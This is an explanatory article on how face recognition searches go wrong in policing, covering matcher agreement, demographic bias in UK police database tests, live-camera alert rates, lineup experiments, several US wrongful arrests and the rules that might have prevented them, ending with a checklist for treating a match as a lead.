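With good images, the agreement method wrongly accepted about 6% of mate-absent searches in most galleries and 8% in the smallest. Pangelinan and colleagues attribute these errors to matchers that "happen to disagree", but their method rejects a search when the matchers disagree, which is the correct result when the person is not in the gallery. The errors must come from searches in which all ten matchers chose the same stranger.

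Their results with fewer matchers suggest that this happens because some strangers score as similar to the probe on every network. With one stored image per man, two matchers chose the same wrong person in about 35% of mate-absent searches. All ten did so in 5.7%, whereas they would have agreed in fewer than one search in 10,000 if each further matcher had an independent 35% chance of agreeing with the first.

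The ten networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values, so they probably share many mistakes. Networks trained on different data might agree on fewer strangers, but they might also agree less often on true mates. Using more matchers already reduces agreement on true mates. On the worst probes in the gallery with one image per man, going from two matchers to ten raised the mate-absent recall from 75% to 98% and lowered the mate-present recall from 52% to 28%.

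The study has other limits. It used only Black men, so it can't show whether the method works equally well for other groups. The researchers degraded good mugshots artificially, and each probe had only one fault, but a picture from a shop camera may be blurred, badly lit and taken from above. The largest gallery had about 52,000 images. In a gallery of millions, some stranger is more likely to look so similar that every matcher picks him.

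### One stored image or four

With probes of 18 by 18 pixels, agreement recognised 78.1% of the mate-present searches when the gallery stored one image per man and 88.6% when it stored four. Recall on mate-absent searches hardly changed, at 96.4% and 96.8%.

| Probe | One stored image | Four stored images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 99.9% | 100% |
| 18 × 18 pixels | 78.1% | 88.6% |
| 14 × 14 pixels | 27.7% | 36.9% |

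Extra images help because the probe has to resemble only one of them. If a man had a beard in only one photograph, a bearded probe can match that one. Good mugshots left almost no room for improvement. Extra images also helped the fixed threshold on probes of 18 by 18 pixels, raising its mate-present recall from 22.8% to 43.7%, still less than half the recall that agreement achieved.

Storing more images of everyone also gives each stranger more chances to match. On good probes, the threshold that balanced the two errors rose from 0.455 with one image per man to 0.519 with four. A police force that adds old photographs to its gallery without raising the threshold should expect more false positives.

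### Look at the person's other photographs

Extra stored images can also help to check a match after the search. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) checks the ranks of the top-ranked person's other photographs. If he is the person in the probe, those photographs should also rank near the top. If he came first only because of a similar beard or expression, they may be hundreds of places down.

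For example, if a man's four photographs rank 1, 2, 3 and 6, he is probably the person in the probe, but if they rank 1, 310, 1,450 and 4,200, he is probably a lookalike. Bhatta and colleagues trained a small network to tell these cases apart from the ranks of three additional photographs. They ran each probe twice, once with the same person's other photographs in the gallery and once without them, so guessing would be right half the time.

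With AdaFace, the same type of matcher as in the 2026 study, the method was right for 97.7% of searches with good probes of Black men, 97.4% with blurred probes and 93.3% with probes reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. With an older matcher, FaceNet, accuracy fell from 93.5% on good probes to 54.1% on the reduced ones. If the matcher can't place a man's photographs close together, their ranks contain little information.

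Bhatta and colleagues report only about 71% accuracy for a score threshold, even on good probes. That probably overstates their method's advantage, because the fixed threshold in the 2026 study was right 99.8% of the time on good mugshots from the same collection. A stronger competitor, which combines a person's stored images into one embedding, scored 93.5% on the reduced probes, slightly better than the rank method.

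The rank method also needs several photographs of each person, so it can't be used for someone with only one on file. Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each demographic group and each type of degradation, so a police force would have to choose the right one for each probe.

### The UK police database

Police in the UK run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software the database used, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, with pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). Most of the pictures were good, with the eyes about 200 pixels apart. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in which the gallery held another picture of the person and 3,914 in which it did not.

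Without a threshold, the program ranked the mate first in 3,510 of the 3,513 mate-present searches. But it also returned somebody in every mate-absent search, so the laboratory tested several thresholds. In the table, "Mate returned" is the share of mate-present searches that returned the mate (100% minus the FNIR). The other rows give the FPIR.

| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
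| Mate returned, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positives, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

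At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for Black women was about 100 times that for white women. The ratio falls to about 12 at 0.75 and 5 at 0.7, as expected from the bell curves in the previous section, but the gap in percentage points grows. Young people also had more false positives. At 0.8, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

The exact ratio at 0.8 is uncertain because the test included 60 Black women, whose rate of 9.9% has a standard error of 2.6 points, and because the rate for white women depends on very few false positives. But the difference between white people and the other two groups was far too large to be due to chance.

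Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed all the false positives in the test, but the search then missed matches more often for some groups than for others. It returned the correct match for 99.0% of probes of Asian men and 83.0% of probes of Black men.

The Home Office says that, at the setting the police use, the software returned the mate in over 99% of the test searches where the gallery contained one. In the table, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to give the actual threshold.

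### From 180,000 images to 19 million

The test gallery was about a hundredth the size of the real one and was deliberately balanced, with about 30,000 images from each of the six groups in the table. If the real database followed the arrest figures that the National Physical Laboratory gives, about 1% of its images, or roughly 190,000, would show Black women. That is about six times as many as in the test. If all false matches for a Black woman came from her own group and the comparisons were independent, the 9.9% rate at a threshold of 0.8 would rise to nearly 50%.

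Under the same assumption, the database would hold about 13 million images of white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. With that many images, even a very low false match rate per comparison could produce frequent false positives. The test is good evidence that the software confuses some groups more than others, but its percentages don't apply directly to the real database.

A false positive in this kind of search mainly harms the person in the gallery, who may become a suspect. The laboratory therefore calculated who would be the top candidate in mate-absent searches if the demographics of the probes matched arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 9% of these wrong candidates but 1% of the probes, while white men made up 29% of the wrong candidates and 69% of the probes. These figures again assume the balanced gallery.

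### What the police did with the result

Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs' council raised the threshold, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. (Accounts of the timing differ. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates both the announcement of the change and its reversal to November 2024.)

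It isn't clear how many of the lost leads were correct. On the laboratory's good pictures, even a threshold of 0.9 would have kept 92% of the mates, so most of the lost results would have been false. But police probes are often much worse. In the study by Pangelinan and colleagues, a threshold that worked on good pictures rejected two thirds of the mate-present searches with moderate blur. The higher threshold may also have removed many correct leads. To find out, the police would need to search with real probes of people whose identity they had confirmed in other ways.

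The Home Office published the laboratory's report in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before, and called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). The police were still using a 2020 version of the software, although Cognitec had updated it several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

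By then the Home Office had bought a replacement from the company Idemia, and the laboratory tested it on the same volunteers. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), every mate scored at least 3981 and no stranger scored above 3051. Any threshold between those scores gave no errors for any group.

At a lower threshold of 2010, the FPIR was 5.0% overall, 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the differences between ethnic groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. The replacement may therefore still have some bias, but a suitable threshold keeps it from affecting results on good pictures.

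A larger gallery would raise the highest score a stranger gets, but probably not to the level of true mates' scores when the pictures are good. In the test, the FPIR fell from 10% to 1% as the threshold rose from 1860 to 2343. If the FPIR keeps falling tenfold for every 480 points or so, a threshold of 3500 would give an FPIR below 1% with 19 million images. Bad probes are a greater worry, because they lower the scores of true mates, and the test included few or none.

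The Home Office expected to test the replacement in operation in early 2026. Later that year, the government was planning to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Biometric Update also reports that a police inspection in 2026 couldn't establish whether the old software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

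### Eight wrong alerts

Live systems compare every face that passes a camera against a watchlist of people the police want to find. Almost all of these searches are mate-absent, so the choice of denominator matters a lot.

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, quotes results that Western Australia Police reported from a live trial in 2026. The system scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of which pointed to the wrong person. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009%, which is eight out of the 905,000 faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.8%, or about one in 26.

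Both figures are correct. The 0.0009% is close to an FPIR and describes the risk to a passerby who isn't on the watchlist. An officer who has just received an alert needs the 3.8%, which is the share of alerts that were wrong. This share also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the same system had scanned 905,000 faces on streets where nobody was wanted, it would still have produced about eight alerts, all of them wrong.

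London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. That is 0.5% of alerts and, by POST's figure, 0.0003% of faces. The London error rate is about an eighth of the Australian rate when measured per alert, and about a third when measured per face. Part of the per-alert difference is due to alerts being more common in London, at roughly one for every 1,600 faces, compared with one for every 4,300 in Australia.

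Neither denominator includes the wanted people a system misses. Essex Police hired actors, put them on the watchlist and had them walk past its cameras. Biometric Update reports that the system correctly identified 50.7% of them, although the same company's software had identified 89% in the laboratory. Essex had earlier reported one wrong alert in more than 383,000 match attempts.

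## Act on a face match

After a search returns its candidates, three more steps usually come before an arrest. An examiner compares the candidates with the probe and picks one. A witness looks at a photo lineup, which mixes the candidate's photograph with "fillers", pictures of people the police know to be innocent. A judge then reads a summary of the evidence and decides whether to sign a warrant. The examiner and the witness don't check the search independently, because both judge how much the candidate looks like the culprit, and the search picked the candidate for that resemblance.

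### Why the later checks aren't independent

Suppose an examiner would wrongly accept 5% of random strangers, and a witness would wrongly pick 5% of them. If the errors were independent, both checks would fail for one stranger in 400. But when the person sought isn't in the database, the search returns close lookalikes, not random strangers. If the examiner accepts 30% of these lookalikes and the witness picks 20%, both checks fail for 6% of them, or 24 times as often, if the errors are still independent. The true rate is probably higher, because the closest lookalikes will tend to fool both people.

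A time card is an independent check on a face match because it records where a man was, and looking like a car thief in Jacksonville doesn't make him any more likely to have been there that day.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, describes a further problem with lineups in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026) for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a false match. Police choose fillers (the other people in the lineup) who look like the suspect. The suspect is there because he looks like the culprit, so the fillers resemble the culprit only indirectly. Even an innocent suspect is therefore likely to match the witness's memory more closely than the fillers do.

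### Examiners and candidate lists

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies of how examiners review the candidates an algorithm returns. White and colleagues (2015) gave professional face examiners a probe photograph and the eight passport photographs that an algorithm from before deep learning ranked as most similar, out of a gallery of more than a million. The examiners were right about 70% of the time.

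Clothier and colleagues (2024) compared older algorithms with newer ones and found that examiners performed worse with the better algorithms, which produce lists of strangers who look more like the probe. Examiners chose the right person less often when he was on the list and rejected the whole list less often when he wasn't.

A police force may still have reason to replace its old software, since a better algorithm also puts the right person on the list more often. Suppose an old algorithm lists him in 80% of mate-present searches, and examiners identify him in 70% of the searches that list him. If a new algorithm raises the first figure to 98% but the second falls to 60%, overall success rises slightly, from 56% to 59%. In mate-absent searches, though, the new algorithm's only effect is to list strangers who look more like the person being sought.

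Heyer and colleagues (2018) tested Australian government examiners on lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With longer lists, the examiners picked more wrong people and found fewer right ones. Faster decisions were also more accurate, perhaps because easy comparisons take less time. Real lists can be longer than those tested. In the case of Robert Williams, the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs and got 243 candidates, from which an examiner picked the ninth. Detroit police then wrongly arrested Williams in 2020.

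### An experiment with lineups

In July 2026, Argueta and colleagues published what they describe as the first test of how gallery size affects the witness's step. The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, and each of them did the following for six different "culprits":

1. Study one mugshot of the culprit, then sort eight more into four pictures of him and four of other men. Nobody could continue until the sorting was right, which usually took one to five minutes.
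2. Take a break of one minute.
3. Look at six mugshots one at a time, and answer yes or no to each.
4. Rate the decision from 1 to 10 for confidence.

Five of the six mugshots were fillers. The sixth showed either the culprit, in a new picture, or the innocent man who ranked first when an ArcFace network searched a gallery for the culprit. The galleries held 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, all of Black men, from the MORPH collection used in the last section.

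| Sixth mugshot | Picked the culprit | Picked the innocent lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The culprit | 54.9% | – | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | – | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | – | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | – | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the two smaller galleries, students picked the lookalike only slightly more often than the average filler (8.2% against 6.4%, and 8.7% against 6.8%). With the largest gallery, they picked the lookalike more than twice as often as the average filler (20.2% against 8.5%). They also picked somebody in 62.5% of those lineups, not far below the 69.6% when the culprit was present.

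The table also gives a rough idea of how much an identification strengthens a face-search lead. Students picked the culprit 2.7 times as often as the lookalike from the largest gallery (54.9% against 20.2%). If half of a police force's leads are right, a witness picking the suspect raises the chance that he is the culprit from 50% to 73%, or to 87% with lookalikes from the smallest gallery. If only one lead in ten is right, a pick from a lineup with largest-gallery lookalikes raises the chance from 10% to 23%, which is still far too low to justify an arrest.

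### How far the experiment can be trusted

Going by the percentages, students picked the lookalike from the largest gallery in 21 of 104 lineups. If the lineups were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 29%. But they weren't independent, because the same students saw the same few faces. Only six culprits appeared with the largest gallery, each with one lookalike, so one or two unusually close lookalikes could account for much of the effect.

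The lookalikes' average cosine similarity to the culprits also rose oddly across the three galleries, from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41. The second increase is more than twice the first, although the gallery grew tenfold in the first step and only about fivefold in the second. The largest gallery came from a later version of MORPH, which may be part of the reason. If that version still listed a man under two identities, an "innocent" lookalike could have been the culprit himself. Argueta and colleagues cleaned the data, so this is only a possibility, but someone should check the six pictures.

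Their claim about confidence is weaker. Students who picked someone gave an average confidence of 5.8, 5.4 and 6.2 for the three galleries, and 7.5 when the culprit was present. The average for the largest gallery differed significantly from the middle one (p = 0.012) but not from the smallest (p = 0.205). These averages also include students who picked a filler, and about two thirds of the picks with the largest gallery were fillers, so the averages don't show how sure students were about the lookalike.

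The results may not carry over to other groups, because every face belonged to a Black man. Argueta and colleagues recorded the students' gender but not their race, so they couldn't test whether students did worse with faces from a group other than their own. They also put the top-ranked image into the lineup without having an examiner review it. They argue that a review wouldn't change the conclusion, but they didn't test this. Their argument is plausible, since any lookalike that gets past an examiner is likely to be a close one.

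Several other differences suggest that real lineups are worse. The students picked the culprit only 55% of the time, even though they had studied five pictures of him minutes earlier. Real witnesses may have seen him for only seconds, months before. The experiment's fillers were chosen to resemble the culprit, which protects an innocent suspect more than fillers chosen to resemble the suspect. Police galleries are also far larger than the experiment's. On balance, the experiment is decent evidence that a close lookalike can mislead a witness, but 20.2% is not a figure to apply to real cases.

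### Robert Dillon

On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The account that follows comes from the ACLU in Dillon's complaint, and no court has yet decided how much of it is true.

An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office apparently ran these pictures through a face search and reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features". The sergeant apparently didn't pass on how many candidates the search had returned or how they scored. The 93% had no clear meaning without the false match rate at that score.

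The investigator then made three checks:

- He phoned Dillon, who said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose.
- He asked for licence plate records. Cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- He had a colleague show a lineup to the restaurant's manager, more than two months after the incident. She wrote that she was "100%" sure it was Dillon.

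Only the lineup supported the match, and nobody showed the lineup to the girl. The plate records were weak evidence of Dillon's innocence, because he could have come in somebody else's car. But the manager had also called the suspect a regular customer, which Dillon was unlikely to be because he lived five hours away. The investigator could have looked for the suspect in older footage or asked McDonald's for its mobile ordering records, but apparently did neither.

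His warrant application included the 93% match and the manager's identification. It left out the phone call, the scar, the plate records and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024. Police arrested Dillon that month and held him overnight, and he pledged the title to his truck to get out on bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

Dillon sued in June 2026. The original defendants included the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the state's FACES face database, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The July amended complaint names only the city, the investigator, the sergeant and the Jacksonville sheriff.

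### Jalil Richardson

In April 2025, a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met outside a supermarket. Investigators searched with surveillance footage from the car park and got an "85% match" with Jalil Richardson, who lived nearly 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*). *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) gives a different account of the search, involving a fake Georgia ID.

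The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, both picked Richardson from a lineup. The eyewitness evidence was better than in Dillon's case because both men had spent about half an hour with the seller. According to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the State Attorney's Office considered the match and the two identifications enough for probable cause, the standard for an arrest in the United States.

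But the brothers' judgments were not independent of the search or of each other. Both remembered the same seller, and the police showed both of them the same man, whom software had selected because he looked like the seller. If Richardson's picture looked enough like the seller to convince one brother, it was fairly likely to convince the other.

Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. His lawyer then produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina at the time of the sale, and prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026. Police could have learned this before the arrest with one call to his employer. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

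### Angela Lipps

In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake documents to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the fake IDs through face recognition software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who says she had never been to North Dakota (Gulf News, *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*). The software was Clearview AI's, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

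The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the bank's surveillance pictures. As Fargo's police chief at the time explained, the photograph on a fake ID may not show the person who carries it (FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*). If the thief had used a picture of Lipps from the web, the search result could have been correct even though Lipps was innocent, so a better algorithm can't prevent that kind of mistake.

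Lipps alleges that her face, build and tattoos differ from those of the woman in the surveillance footage, and that a West Fargo investigator with the same lead decided not to seek a warrant. Police arrested her on 14 July 2025. She spent more than three months in custody in Tennessee, part of it for unrelated probation violations, before police took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then used bank records to show that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and she left jail around Christmas Eve.

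In September 2026 she sued the city and a detective for $10 million. They answered that the arrest may have been a mistake but broke no law, and that investigators had used methods besides face recognition. The city also admitted that its police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training, as Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports. Fargo police have since stopped using leads from West Fargo's system.

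Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a similar third case in Jacksonville. The search correctly identified a man's face, but an impersonator had stolen his photographs.

### Fifteen known cases

By mid-2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. In more than half of the cases, a witness had picked the innocent person from a photo lineup.

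Fifteen is the number of known cases, and it can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many searches police ran and how many arrests followed. It is also very likely too low, because cases can take years to come out. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in June 2021, but the public didn't learn of it until April 2026. Other defendants may never find out that a search led police to them, or may be unable to challenge it. Jacksonville police arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 after a search with low confidence. He has always maintained that the match was false, but before his trial he couldn't get enough information about the search to contest it.

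### The case for the police

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office calls face recognition "just one tool in a large toolbox" and denies that it was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest. Its sheriff had earlier told Action News Jax that he would "probably kick" a detective out of his office for bringing him a face match as probable cause. McConvey reports that the Pinellas sheriff's office insists its results are never "matches".

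This is the right principle, and the office had more than a match against Richardson. But the other tools it described were two lineups built around the search result, and it didn't specify the "other information" it mentioned. Because both lineups depended on the match, the three together were much weaker evidence than three independent sources would have been.

The stronger argument for the police is that the technology helps them catch people. London's Metropolitan Police credits its live cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. An officer beside a live camera can also ask the person for identification, so a wrong alert is easier to correct than a mistaken warrant issued months later and hundreds of miles away. But not every arrest leads to a conviction, and police might have found some of these people without the cameras.

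Witnesses picked innocent people from lineups long before face recognition existed, so a fair comparison would be between investigations that used a face search and similar ones that didn't. Police forces could help by recording how each lead turned out, including the leads that were wrong.

### Rules, and what they would have prevented

Many police forces already tell their officers that a face match is only a lead. Jacksonville Beach had such a policy when its investigator applied for Dillon's warrant. The policy didn't specify what other evidence he needed, so he could treat the lineup as confirmation.

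Detroit went further in 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a match followed only by a lineup. They also need independent evidence before holding a lineup. Those rules would probably have prevented three wrongful arrests in Detroit between 2019 and 2023, all of which followed a false match and a lineup. Indiana law has also required independent evidence before a lineup since 2026. Neither Detroit's policy nor Indiana's law fully specifies how strong that evidence must be, and an officer might argue that a similar height and build is enough.

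In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit proceed against a detective who had used face recognition to identify him as a check fraud suspect. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to believe that Osorio would not have faced a warrant if the detective had fully explained how he reached his conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow this early trial court ruling, and it leaves open whether a lineup counts as corroboration.

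The table gives a judgement of whether each rule would have prevented the three arrests.

| Rule | Dillon | Richardson | Lipps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A match is only a lead | No, the policy existed | No | Doubtful |
| No lineup without other evidence (Detroit, Indiana) | Very likely | Probably | Only if police relied on a lineup |
| No arrest on a match and a lineup alone (Detroit) | Very likely | Probably | Probably |
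| No arrest on an uncorroborated match (Kentucky) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| The judge sees the contrary evidence | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |

The entries for Lipps assume that her account is right and that Fargo's police had little besides the match. At least twenty US jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police use of face recognition. A ban everywhere would have prevented all three arrests, but police would also have lost the correct leads.

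Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or a suspect in certain serious crimes. For searches of recorded pictures, Article 26 will bar police from making a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. As with the Kentucky ruling, much depends on whether a lineup counts as evidence beyond that output. Article 14 will also require two competent people to confirm a match, though national law can exempt the police. Two people would catch careless errors, but a close lookalike could mislead them both.

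The UK has no statute specifically on police face recognition. Police rely on their general powers, within the limits of data protection, equality and human rights law. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use it. The government has since announced plans for tighter rules and oversight. In England and Wales, an arrest requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, and no statute specifies whether a face match provides them. A video lineup there must include at least eight other people who resemble the suspect as far as possible. That is more people than in an American lineup, but the lineup has the same weakness when police found the suspect through a face search.

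### A checklist for using a match as a lead

1. Search with the original video file, not a photograph of a screen. Record where the probe came from, and check that it shows the culprit. A picture from an ID card or a social media account may show somebody whose photograph the culprit stole.
2. Ask for the full candidate list, the scores, the size of the gallery and the false match rate at the top score. Don't convert the score into a probability of guilt.
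3. Give two examiners a short list, without the scores or the ranking, and let each answer "none of these" before they confer. Treat their agreement as a check for carelessness rather than as new evidence.
4. Compare scars, tattoos, height and build with the footage. If the gallery holds other photographs of the candidate, check whether they also rank near the top.
5. Look first for evidence that could clear the person, such as work records, bank transactions, phone location and travel. Follow up other leads to the culprit as well, such as payment records and older footage.
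6. Hold a lineup only if evidence unrelated to the face already points to the person. Use a recent photograph, choose fillers who fit the witness's description of the culprit, and have an officer who doesn't know which picture is the suspect's run it. Write down the witness's exact words.
7. In the warrant application, describe the probe's quality and the number of candidates, explain that the lineup followed from the search, and include everything that points the other way.
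8. Before the arrest, check again whether the person could have been at the scene, especially if they live far away or months have passed.
9. Record the outcome, including when the lead was wrong, so that the force can work out how often its leads are right.
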